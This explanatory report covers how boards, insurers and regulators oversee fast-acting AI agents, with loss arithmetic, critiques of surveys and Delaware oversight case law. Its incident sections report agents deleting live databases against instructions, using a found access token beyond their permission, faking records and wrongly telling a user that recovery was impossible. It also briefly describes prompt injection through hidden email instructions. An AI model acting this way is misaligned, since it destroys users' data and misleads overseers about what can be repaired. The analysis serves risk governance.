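# How boards, insurers and regulators respond to AI systems that act faster than they can be supervised

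## AI agents in companies and the three institutions that watch them

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out through other software, with little or no human approval. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, change computer code and move money. Three institutions have a say over these systems, besides the managers who run them day to day. The board of directors decides how much risk the company may take. Its insurers decide which losses they will pay for, and at what price. Public authorities write rules and check whether companies follow them. All three developed their working habits around the pace at which people make decisions. Boards meet a few times a year, insurance policies usually run for twelve months, and a new rule can take years, while an agent can finish a piece of work in minutes.

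### From a request to a finished action

The Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes agents as the latest stage of AI development in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Traditional AI learns from past data to make predictions, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Generative AI produces new text, images or code when a user asks for them, and agents also take actions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) give placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as typical actions in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and add that today's agents run on large language models, the kind of model that powers chatbots.

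Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her lamp arrived broken and she wants a refund. A chatbot replies with an explanation of the returns policy, perhaps with a link to a form, and an employee handles the refund later. Older automation can pay the refund by itself, but only under rules a programmer wrote, such as paying if the customer ticked "damaged", the order is less than 30 days old and the price is under $50. A complaint that the rules don't cover goes to a person.

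An agent starts from the customer's message and a goal such as "resolve this complaint within the returns policy". The language model turns the goal into a plan: find the order, check the policy, look at the photograph, choose between refund and replacement, pay, and write to the customer. It carries out the plan with tools, which are other software that the developers have connected to the model. One tool looks up orders, another instructs the payment system, and another sends email. Each tool returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next step. If the records show that the customer bought two lamps, the agent may ask her which one broke or work this out from the photograph. The process repeats until the model determines that the goal has been met. By then, the shop has paid out money and made the customer a written promise.

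Nobody wrote that sequence of steps beforehand, and the same complaint worded differently might produce another one. Agents are useful mostly because this flexibility lets them handle cases no programmer foresaw, but it also prevents anyone from reviewing everything an agent will do before it acts.

The consequences of a mistake also change when an AI system can act. Trout and colleagues compare a chatbot at Air Canada with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honor, but this false statement cost money only once a customer relied on it. The Replit agent was told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records, which did damage directly. Outsiders can also cause such errors through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, so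 that it follows the attacker's wishes instead of its owner's.

### Why approval stops working

Companies have usually guarded against bad AI outputs by having a person check them before they take effect, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) surveyed 3,500 UK businesses by telephone in early 2025. Among those that used AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking and only 2% reported none. Most of these firms were using AI to produce text. Human checking makes sense for text because a bad draft does no harm until somebody sends it, and the company can hold the person who approves it responsible.

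Approval can also work for agents if the company chooses carefully what people approve. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud, building on systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. The agent proposes rules to catch the fraud, and analysts approve every rule before the bank applies it. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. There are too many signals for people to review, but the analysts can keep up with the rules.

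The online shop has no such shortcut if it wants a person to approve every action. Say its agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and takes six actions on each. At 30 seconds per approval, the 6,000 approvals take 50 hours, which is the full working day of more than six employees. People who have watched a system get thousands of actions right also tend to stop reading closely. The Financial Stability Board calls this automation bias and lists it among the things that weaken human oversight.

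The shop could require approval only for the payment. That would cut the work to a sixth, but the approver would see a plausible refund and might miss the misread order that led to it. This matters more on longer tasks, because an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a 300-step task contains no error is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so roughly one task in four would contain a mistake. Real errors are not independent, and an agent will often notice and repair its own, so the figure is only a rough guide to how small error rates add up.

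The Financial Stability Board concludes that as the use of agents grows, it becomes impractical for people to monitor their decisions in real time, and that agents may depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in. Many of their actions are also hard to undo. Companies therefore let agents act alone on more tasks and have people step in periodically or when an alert sounds, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop.

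### How many companies use agents

Official surveys cover AI use in general but provide little data on agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to May 2026. By early October the share among firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7%, a six-survey average that the programmer Willison (2026) drew from the Bureau's data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, though only a tenth of those used it extensively. Neither source separates out agents, and Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts "virtual agents or chat bots" in a single category. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation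 and Technology did ask about agents in early 2025, and found them at 7% of businesses that used AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The 2026 figures on agents come from consultancy, university and investment firm surveys. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of respondents were adopting agents; according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 29% were still running pilots. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes an investment firm's survey that found 44% adoption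 among large and growing Canadian companies that sell software to other businesses, which are not typical of companies in general. Agents are probably common at large companies and in finance, often as trials, and still unusual at small firms.

### What a board can do

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners. It appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and leaves managers to run the business. In some countries the board only supervises the executives, while in others it also sets the general framework for managing the company.

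A board controls AI agents mainly by setting limits in advance. It decides the company's risk appetite, which is the kinds and amount of risk the company may take, and managers turn that into working rules. The board can also forbid a use outright, and the Financial Stability Board gives the example of a ban on fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. Because the board controls resources, it can insist that the company hire people who understand the systems it has bought.

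Directors learn about an agent almost entirely from reports that managers prepare, including risk and performance reports, accounts of failures and what managers did about them, and audit findings. If the board meets quarterly, directors may hear in March about something that happened in December. The agent may have changed in the meantime, since the outside company that supplies its model can replace that model without adequate notice. Directors can call an extra meeting in an emergency, but only if somebody recognizes the emergency and tells them.

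### What an insurer can do

In an insurance contract, the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses, up to a maximum called the limit. The policyholder usually bears the first part of a loss, called the deductible. A broker helps the policyholder find cover and negotiates the terms. A reinsurer insures the insurer, taking on part of its losses in return for part of its premiums. If a reinsurer becomes more cautious about AI risks, it can therefore affect what cover is available to companies it doesn't deal with directly.

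Insurers make their important decisions at renewal, normally once a year. The company answers a questionnaire about its business, and an underwriter, the insurer's specialist in judging risks, decides whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms. The underwriter can add an exclusion, which removes a kind of loss from cover, or attach an endorsement, which changes what the policy covers. Between renewals the insurer can usually do little. If the online shop renews in January and switches on its refund agent in February, the agent may run for eleven months under a policy whose price was set without considering it.

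Insurers can refuse cover, charge more, or require safeguards, but they cannot order a company to switch an agent off. Their powers have sometimes given them considerable influence. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. They came to use its mark to decide whether to insure a product, and lawmakers later wrote it into law. Trout and colleagues hope for something similar with agents. Trout works for a company that sells AI cover and so has a stake in the idea, but the precedent is real. It depended, though, on hazards that changed slowly enough for engineers to write a standard.

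Businesses buy several policies, and an agent's mistake could lead to a claim under any of these four:

| Policy | What it is for | A mistake that could lead to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to other people, damage to their property, and certain publishing harms such as defamation | A marketing agent publishes a false accusation against a competitor |
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware and network outages, with the cost of responding to them | An agent follows instructions hidden in an email and sends out customer records |
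| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Mistakes and negligence in the policyholder's professional services | An accounting firm's agent files a client's tax return with the wrong figures |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against a company's leaders over how they managed it | Shareholders sue directors over losses from an agent that nobody was monitoring |

Liability cover pays when the policyholder has harmed someone else. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a deleted database. A company may have much more of one than the other. Whether either would pay for an AI agent's mistakes depends on the policy's wording. If the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, any cover for those mistakes is called silent cover, and the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Affirmative cover names the AI risk and commits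 the insurer to paying for it.

### What regulators and supervisors can do

A regulator writes binding rules and can penalize firms that break them. Rulemaking is slow partly by design, because the people a rule will bind can object to a draft. International coordination adds another step. The Financial Stability Board first assessed AI in finance in 2017 and updated its assessment in 2024. On June 10, 2026, it sought comment on proposed practices for adopting AI, with replies due six weeks later, which is quick. But its decisions are not binding, and it does not intend these practices as an international standard. A bank will have to follow them only if its national authority makes them mandatory.

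Banks and insurers also face a supervisor, a public authority that examines firms continuously. Its staff can question managers, call for documents and press for changes under existing rules, without waiting for one about agents. In Britain, the Bank of England and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, made AI a priority for 2026. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes their method as closer attention to AI in regular dialogue with firms, alongside a survey every two years. According to Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the voluntary 2026 survey covers agents, and firms had until July 31 to answer it.

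Most companies outside finance have no supervisor of this kind. The online shop will probably hear from a regulator only after customers complain. Even in finance, examiners may have little experience with AI. Retail Banker International reports that more than 80% of financial firms in the Cambridge survey use AI to some extent, while 48% of the 130 regulatory authorities surveyed were still exploring whether to adopt it or were not engaged with it.

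## Measuring the gap between deployment and approval

Oversight of AI agents can fall behind in three ways. People may take hours to check what an agent has already done. A company may take weeks or months to approve agents that its teams are already using. And regulators and insurers may take years to update their rules and policies as agents gain new abilities. Shortening one of these delays doesn't shorten the others. For example, a bank that approves a new agent within a week may still take a whole weekend to notice that the agent has gone wrong.

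### Three gaps and how to measure them

AI agents can act much faster than people can review their actions. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased that many of a developer's files in under two minutes. At one second per file, a person would need more than 13 hours to check those deletions. The useful measure is detection time, the time between an agent's first wrong action and the moment it is stopped. This includes both noticing the problem and stopping the agent, and one can succeed while the other fails. For example, an alarm may sound at 2 a.m. when nobody with the authority to halt the agent is awake.

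For new deployments, a company can record when a team asked for approval, when it got an answer and when the agent started work. Suppose teams propose 20 agents a month and the reviewers can handle 12. After a year, 96 proposals are waiting, and the newest will wait eight months. Teams then have a strong reason to start without asking. Each team that does shortens the queue and makes the official approval time look better, so the company also has to count the agents running without approval.

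That count may be hard to get. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) combines a large survey with 15 interviews of executives and AI specialists. Some interviewees were discovering that their organizations had put AI models into production without formal oversight or monitoring, and one AI leader found no clear inventory of the tools and models in use. Pressure on reviewers is also likely to rise. A quarter of survey respondents said their organization had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

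How long approval takes is less clear. Deloitte says projects estimated at three months can stretch to 18, but it blames the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, so this is not a measured approval time for banks or large companies. A company can calculate its own approval time from the three dates above.

The gap between capabilities and rules is the hardest to express as one number. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, task length grows eightfold over a twelve-month insurance policy. By renewal, an underwriter who priced an agent able to do an hour's work alone could be insuring one able to do a full day's work. A regulator that needs three years to make a rule would see nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase, if the trend lasted that long.

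Longer tasks don't necessarily lead to larger losses, since a company may keep using an old model, limit what a new one can access or adopt better safeguards. An insurer or regulator can measure the gap more usefully by listing what agents now do that existing rules or policies don't address, and recording how long each item has been on the list.

### What a slow stop costs

A company can estimate the cost of slow detection by multiplying four numbers:

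*loss before stop = actions per hour × error rate × loss per error × detection time*

An imaginary retailer, much larger than the online shop in the earlier example, has an agent that pays 600 refunds of $80 every hour, day and night. The agent normally gets 0.5% of them wrong, and each error costs the retailer the whole refund. That makes three errors an hour, or $240, which the company might accept as a cost of doing business. On Friday evening, a faulty update raises the error rate to 20%.

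| | Wrong refunds per hour | Loss per hour | Loss after 15 minutes | Loss after a 60-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, 0.5% errors | 3 | $240 | $60 | $14,400 |
| After the faulty update, 20% errors | 120 | $9,600 | $2,400 | $576,000 |

The same bad update costs the retailer $2,400 if somebody stops the agent after 15 minutes and $576,000 if it runs for 60 hours. In the formula, halving the error rate saves as much as halving the detection time, but there is usually far more room to improve detection. To reduce the loss by the same factor of 240 through accuracy, the retailer would have to keep the error rate after a bad update below 0.1%, which is lower than the agent's error rate on a normal day.

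The retailer could instead have people check every refund before the money leaves. At three minutes a check, 600 refunds an hour would require 30 people reviewing at all times, including nights and weekends. At $30 an hour each, they would cost $900 an hour to prevent $240 an hour of errors in normal operation. Even if they caught every error, the checks would pay for themselves only if the agent were in the faulty state more than about 7% of the time, or 12 hours a week.

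Detecting a fault takes much less work than preventing every error. One reviewer can check 20 randomly chosen refunds an hour. She will find an error about once every ten hours in normal operation, and about four times an hour after the faulty update. If the retailer halts the agent whenever she finds two errors in the same hour, it has a 93% chance of catching the fault in the first full hour, and will halt the agent about once every nine days in normal operation. Smaller faults take longer to catch. If the update had raised the error rate only to 2%, she would need about 17 hours on average to trigger the halt, by which time the retailer would have lost about $16,000. She also has to recognize a wrong refund from the records, which is easier for a duplicate payment than for a customer's lie.

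The retailer can get the number of refunds from its logs and the cost of an error from its accounts. It can learn the error rate only by checking a sample, and it won't know its detection time until something fails or it runs a drill. The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily, but they may speed up if customers discover that the agent is paying false claims and tell their friends. The retailer may also recover some of the money, which would reduce the loss.

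An agent can also become more accurate while the total losses it causes rise, because companies give it more to do. Trout and colleagues report that an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This suggests that reliability improved, but the incident index mixes misuse with harmful outputs and covers much more than company agents, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also see the worst individual incidents becoming more severe. In the formula, the error rate may be falling while the number of actions and the largest possible loss per error both rise.

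### When one action does all the damage

The retailer loses money gradually, so every hour it cuts from the detection time reduces its losses. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms, could not have limited its loss this way. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it in nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The software company Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

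According to the published account by Railway, the company that hosted the database, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a command to delete the storage volume that held the live data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the request carried valid credentials and the system treated it like any other authorized command. Railway delayed some deletions so that customers could change their minds, but the delay did not cover commands sent this way. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to those commands.

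The agent had finished before anyone stopped it, so what mattered then was how long recovery took. Crane wrote that PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, and he described 30 hours of disruption for the company and its customers. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Railway recovered the database by April 27, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

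In the earlier incident, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, calling it "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development databases from the ones customers depend on, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them.

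Replit and Railway both responded by changing what an agent can reach or how quickly a deletion becomes final. Faster monitoring would not have helped either customer much. The two cases also show why a company shouldn't rely on an agent's account of what went wrong. Lemkin would have given up on recoverable data if he had believed the agent's answer. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model can write a plausible explanation of this kind whether or not it reflects what caused the action, but the list does show that written rules had not been enough to prevent the deletion.

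A third case rests on press reports. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October 2026 that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* adds that the premiere of the program, *The Challenge*, was delayed and that the deletion reportedly destroyed "hundreds of days" of production work. If this is right, the loss was much harder to reverse than the other two, since there may be no hosting company that can restore an edited season.

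There are certainly more such cases. Cyera, which sells security software for AI, counts 188 in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents did damage without an attacker. A count of failures is little help in estimating how often agents fail unless one also knows how many are running. Publicity probably skews the count too. People notice a missing database within minutes, and its owner may complain about it online. A company whose agent has been slightly overpaying refunds for six months may not know, and has little reason to announce it if it finds out.

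### What executives and underwriters believe

Incident reports cannot show whether companies in general are keeping up with their agents, so people who argue that they are not tend to cite surveys. Trout and colleagues rely on three figures: only one in five businesses has a mature model for governing autonomous agents, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters think their clients manage AI risk adequately, and about 60% of business leaders have deliberately slowed AI down. All three figures come from real surveys, but those surveys support less than Trout and colleagues' summary suggests.

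The one-in-five figure comes from a Deloitte survey conducted in August and September 2025. It covered 3,235 people in 24 countries, from directors to top executives, all directly involved in their companies' AI projects. It found that 21% of companies reported mature governance of agents, 23% used agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to do so within two years. The 21% is usually compared with the 74%, which sets current governance against a forecast of adoption. The 21% is also a share of all the companies, including the 77% that used agents minimally or not at all. A company with one agent on trial hardly needs mature governance. To measure the gap, we would need to know what share of the companies that use agents heavily have mature governance, and the headline figures don't include this.

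The size of the gap depends heavily on which adoption figure is used. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites two surveys. In one, by the accounting firm PwC, 79% of 308 senior US executives said in 2025 that their companies were already adopting agents. The other, a survey of 900 executives by the consultancy Protiviti, suggested that more than 68% of organizations would have agents in their core operations by 2026. PwC's figure is more than three times Deloitte's 23%, possibly because "adopting" may include running a single pilot. Deloitte's 21% figure for governance looks dangerously far behind PwC's adoption figure but nearly level with Deloitte's own.

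There is still reason to worry about the 21%, because the companies rated themselves and "mature" is a flattering word. The executives who found unmonitored models in production had presumably thought they knew what was running. Deloitte sells advice on governing AI and benefits if companies feel unprepared, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the problem rather than hide it.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance businesses in the Lloyd's of London market, collected 144 responses in the second and third quarters of 2025, 94% of them from underwriters. Respondents chose among 65 scenarios for losses caused by AI, such as bad professional advice or a system failure, and judged how well clients were managing the risk. In 45% of responses, they judged clients' procedures adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases. In another 37%, they judged the procedures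 adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in 18%, inadequate. The "nearly half" that Trout and colleagues quote matches only the first answer. The two favorable answers total 82%, so respondents were more confident than the quotation implies.

Trout and colleagues see a disconnect between these underwriters and the businesses in Deloitte's survey. The comparison is shaky because the underwriters were judging all kinds of AI, most of it probably not agents, and a company can manage a chatbot adequately without mature governance of agents. Lloyd's underwriters may also choose better-run clients. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt it explains the whole difference.

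A more serious problem is that the underwriters had little information. Many told the association that the questions were hard to answer, because insurers are remote from their clients' use of AI, collect little data about it when they write a policy, and have few AI claims to learn from. In the scenario on professional advice, 89% of respondents judged clients' risk management adequate, but a third answered "don't know" when asked whether those clients were testing their AI properly. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so the 89% represents at most 17 people. The survey is good evidence that underwriters were relaxed about AI in mid-2025, but it does little to show that their confidence was justified.

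Unlike the other figures, the one on deliberate slowing suggests caution about deployment. Apotheker's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) reports that 60% of chief executives admitted to intentionally slowing implementation because of possible errors and malfunctions. The figure applies to chief executives, not to business leaders generally, as Trout and colleagues have it. Apotheker is the chief marketing officer of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which ran the survey. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) gives the sample as 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. Its slides don't include the question about slowing down, so it is hard to know whether respondents had delayed one project by a week or their whole program by a year.

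Even so, 60% of the chief executives said they had held back at least once, although admitting it could make them look timid. They had strong reasons to hurry, since half of those surveyed believed that their jobs depended on getting AI right, and about 90% expected agents to produce a measurable return in 2026. The Financial Stability Board describes a similar pattern in banking, where AI adoption is speeding up overall but banks remain more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing parts of the business. Many companies seem to be moving quickly where they think mistakes would do little harm and slowly where they think mistakes would do serious harm. That is sensible as long as they can tell which is which, but PocketOS had no reason to expect serious harm from a routine coding task.

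Boards may also push back against cautious chief executives. In March 2026 BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports that 61% of the chief executives agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation". Chief executives are not neutral judges of their own boards, and some may have been excusing slow progress. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that boards mainly restrain managers who want to go too fast. In many companies, the directors who are supposed to set limits on agents may be pressing for more of them.

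## What the law and investors expect of a board

Directors have a legal duty to watch for serious trouble inside the company, whether they push managers to use more AI agents or hold them back. In the United States, this duty comes mainly from the law of the state where the company is incorporated. For about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, that state is Delaware, according to Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank. Delaware judges call it the duty of oversight, and a lawsuit over a breach is called a Caremark claim, after the 1996 case that shaped the duty.

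### From Caremark to Marchand

Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused its employees of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. The judge, William Allen, thought the shareholders would probably lose and approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. He added that directors could be liable for wrongdoing they had not known about, but only after "a sustained and systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to ensure that a reasonable reporting system existed (quoted in *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009).

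The Delaware Supreme Court made this explanation binding in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so never learn of the problems it should have shown them. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (McCormick, 2025), the head of Delaware's specialist business court uses the usual names for these lawsuits: information-systems claims, over a missing system, and red-flags claims, over ignored warnings. Both claims require that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The shareholders in *Stone* lost. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but the directors had set up a reasonable reporting system.

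For years almost any board seemed able to pass this test. Then the ice cream maker Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The trial judge dismissed the shareholders' claim because the company had a sanitation manual, procedures for complaints, a safety auditor and managers who reported regularly to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety and no rule that managers must bring safety problems to the directors, who heard only what managers chose to tell them. The directors also pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration regulated the company closely. *The Blue Bell Ice Cream Listeria Outbreak and Its Fallout* (Food Safety News, 2019) recounts the judges' reply that following the agency's rules showed at most what management was doing and did not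 amount to monitoring by the board.

After Marchand, a board has to make a good faith effort to set up reporting on the company's central compliance risks, which come from the laws it would be most damaging to break. An ice cream company's directors, for example, must have some regular way to hear about contamination, but they have wide discretion over how to design it.

### Why careless directors are usually safe

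Delaware law requires directors to make decisions attentively and with enough information (the duty of care) and to act honestly in the company's interest (the duty of loyalty). Since 1986 it has let companies put a clause in their charter, the founding document, that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Without such a clause, few people would risk their savings to sit on a board. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. If it did, shareholders could recover nothing from a director who knowingly neglected the company.

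In *Stone*, the judges classified oversight failures as disloyalty, because a director who knows she isn't doing her job and lets that continue isn't serving the company. This classification removes the charter's protection, as Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains, but it also requires plaintiffs to show what the directors knew and intended. Even gross negligence is not enough, as Judge Zurn wrote in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

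If the board of the large retailer with the refund agent misunderstands the error rate in a quarterly report and approves an expansion, the directors have been careless at most. But they have acted in bad faith if they tell managers to stop sending reports on the agent because they would rather not know. Directors seldom put such a motive in writing, so judges have to infer it from minutes, presentations and committee charters.

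Shareholders who bring a Caremark claim also face a procedural obstacle. They sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company, so they must first ask the board to bring the case itself. They can skip this step only if they show with specific facts that too many directors cannot decide impartially, usually because those directors would probably be liable. Most claims fail at this stage, before anyone has testified.

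### Teligent and Boeing

Two recent rulings depended heavily on the boards' own records. Teligent made generic drugs, which it could not sell without FDA approval. Between 2016 and 2021 the agency sent it nine letters about its laboratories and manufacturing. No board committee was responsible for complying with FDA rules, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings never mention those rules. After the first critical inspection, the chief executive suggested adding a slide about it to the board's presentation, but the chief scientific officer advised against it. The board's minutes first record a discussion of FDA problems more than a year later. Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

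On September 2, 2025, McCormick let the information-systems claim against the directors proceed, calling the facts "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". She dismissed the red-flags claim against them because managers had chosen and framed what the board heard. The directors seemed not to have understood how serious the letters were, which is different from ignoring them. The chief executive and the chief scientific officer had understood, so she did not dismiss the claim that they failed to pass on the warnings. Nobody has proved any of this yet. In August 2026, in a second ruling in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (McCormick, 2026), she refused to let the defendants seek an early judgment on whether a reporting system had existed, because the facts were in dispute.

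Boeing's directors had far more information. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the company settled a shareholder claim over the board's oversight for $237.5 million and created a board committee on aerospace safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Federal inspectors later alleged 97 rule violations. Shareholders sued again, drawing 95 pages of allegations from reports the board had received and arguing that nearly every report was a red flag.

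Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. She found that many of the reports concerned ordinary business problems, such as an inexperienced workforce, while others did not specify the violation or were unrelated to the missing bolts. Boeing's workers had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and managers told the board in 2023 that their efforts to fix this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn still did not count this as a red flag, because managers were working on the problem and had not asked the board to act.

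The two rulings are consistent. Teligent's bankruptcy administrator was suing for the company, had the managers' emails, and needed only a claim that was reasonably conceivable. Boeing's shareholders had to meet the stricter test for suing on a company's behalf, and the board they challenged clearly had a reporting system. Teligent suggests that a board whose agents fail is most at risk if it received no regular reports. Directors who receive regular reports and see managers responding are fairly safe, Boeing suggests, even if the response doesn't work.

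Directors are less safe if they delay action for the sake of revenue. Weeks after Teligent, McCormick let a red-flags claim proceed against directors of Regions Bank. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, explain that the bank had taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice, which she saw as a deliberate choice to find replacement income first. They read the Boeing decision as a return to a narrower view of the duty. That may be right, but Boeing's directors had spent years rebuilding their safety oversight, and a board that had done less would be a better test.

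### What this means for a board whose agents fail

As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over failures to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), and none seems to have done so by early December. The closest case is probably one described in Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor* (2024). A shareholder accused a telecommunications company of failing to stop its parent from pooling customer data to train AI. The judge dismissed the case because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile.

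A judge hearing a claim over an agent would probably first ask whether the agent broke the law or just lost money. In Boeing, Zurn relied on the difference between business risks, which often have no clear right answer, and legal requirements, which directors may not choose to ignore. She also quoted an earlier ruling on the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, in which the judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. That judge treated how much to spend on preventing crimes by outsiders as a business decision, unless a statute or regulation says otherwise. His reasoning would help directors whose agent had obeyed instructions that an attacker hid in an email.

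Here is how four imaginary cases might go. The outcomes are guesses from the existing rulings.

| What the agent did | What the board did | Probable fate of an oversight claim |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid refunds for a weekend | Received no reports on agents | Fails, because the loss came from a business risk |
| Rejected loan applicants on unlawful grounds for a year | Had no regular reporting on lending law | May proceed, as in Teligent |
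| The same | Received regular reports on the problem and on managers' attempts to fix it | Probably fails, as in Boeing |
| The same | Knew the agent was breaking the law and kept it running to protect revenue | May proceed, as in Regions Bank |

The speed of agents makes red-flags claims harder still, because the directors must have seen a warning of similar wrongdoing before the damage. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, which left no time for directors to receive a warning and ignore it. Boeing aimed to tell its directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, which is quick for a board, but the retailer's faulty refund agent would have lost $230,400 in that time. A red-flags claim over an agent would therefore have to rest on earlier incidents that the board knew about and did nothing to prevent from recurring.

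Lawyers disagree about how much the duty adds. Meson argues that a decision to deploy AI is itself "a Caremark event", which exposes directors and officers before anybody switches the tool on, because the duty covers the systems through which a company manages its important risks and AI is becoming one of them. He also argues that the company can't pass the problem to its supplier, citing an analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability at the monthly subscription fee. Akin Gump adds that the law sets minimum requirements for boards in accounting, such as an audit committee with a written charter, but has no equivalent for AI. Even a well-run company may therefore lack the basic reporting that the duty requires.

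Meson's slogan is broader than his argument supports. He accepts that the duty depends on whether an AI system affects a risk at the core of the business or its legal compliance, and gives lending decisions, checks for money laundering and hiring as examples. An agent that schedules meetings is unlikely to qualify. But the duty may also cover agents the company could do without. In Teligent, McCormick warned against reading Marchand as a rule only about "mission critical" risks, since some central compliance risks may not be mission critical. The retailer could survive without its refund agent, but if the agent handles every complaint, consumer law is probably a central compliance risk.

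Ervine (2026), in *Duty of Oversight*, recalls Allen's description of a Caremark claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. The record supports that description. Shareholders took Meta's directors to trial in July 2025 over an $8 billion claim, but the parties settled on the second day. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page describes it as perhaps the first Caremark trial involving a public company's director. Blue Bell's directors became the first to go through a full trial, which ended in March 2026, 30 years after Caremark. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for them "highly probable", although their testimony about the company's reporting had raised concerns with the court. No decision appears to have been issued yet. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark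 Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) said a ruling against the directors could hurt Delaware in its competition with Nevada and Texas for incorporations.

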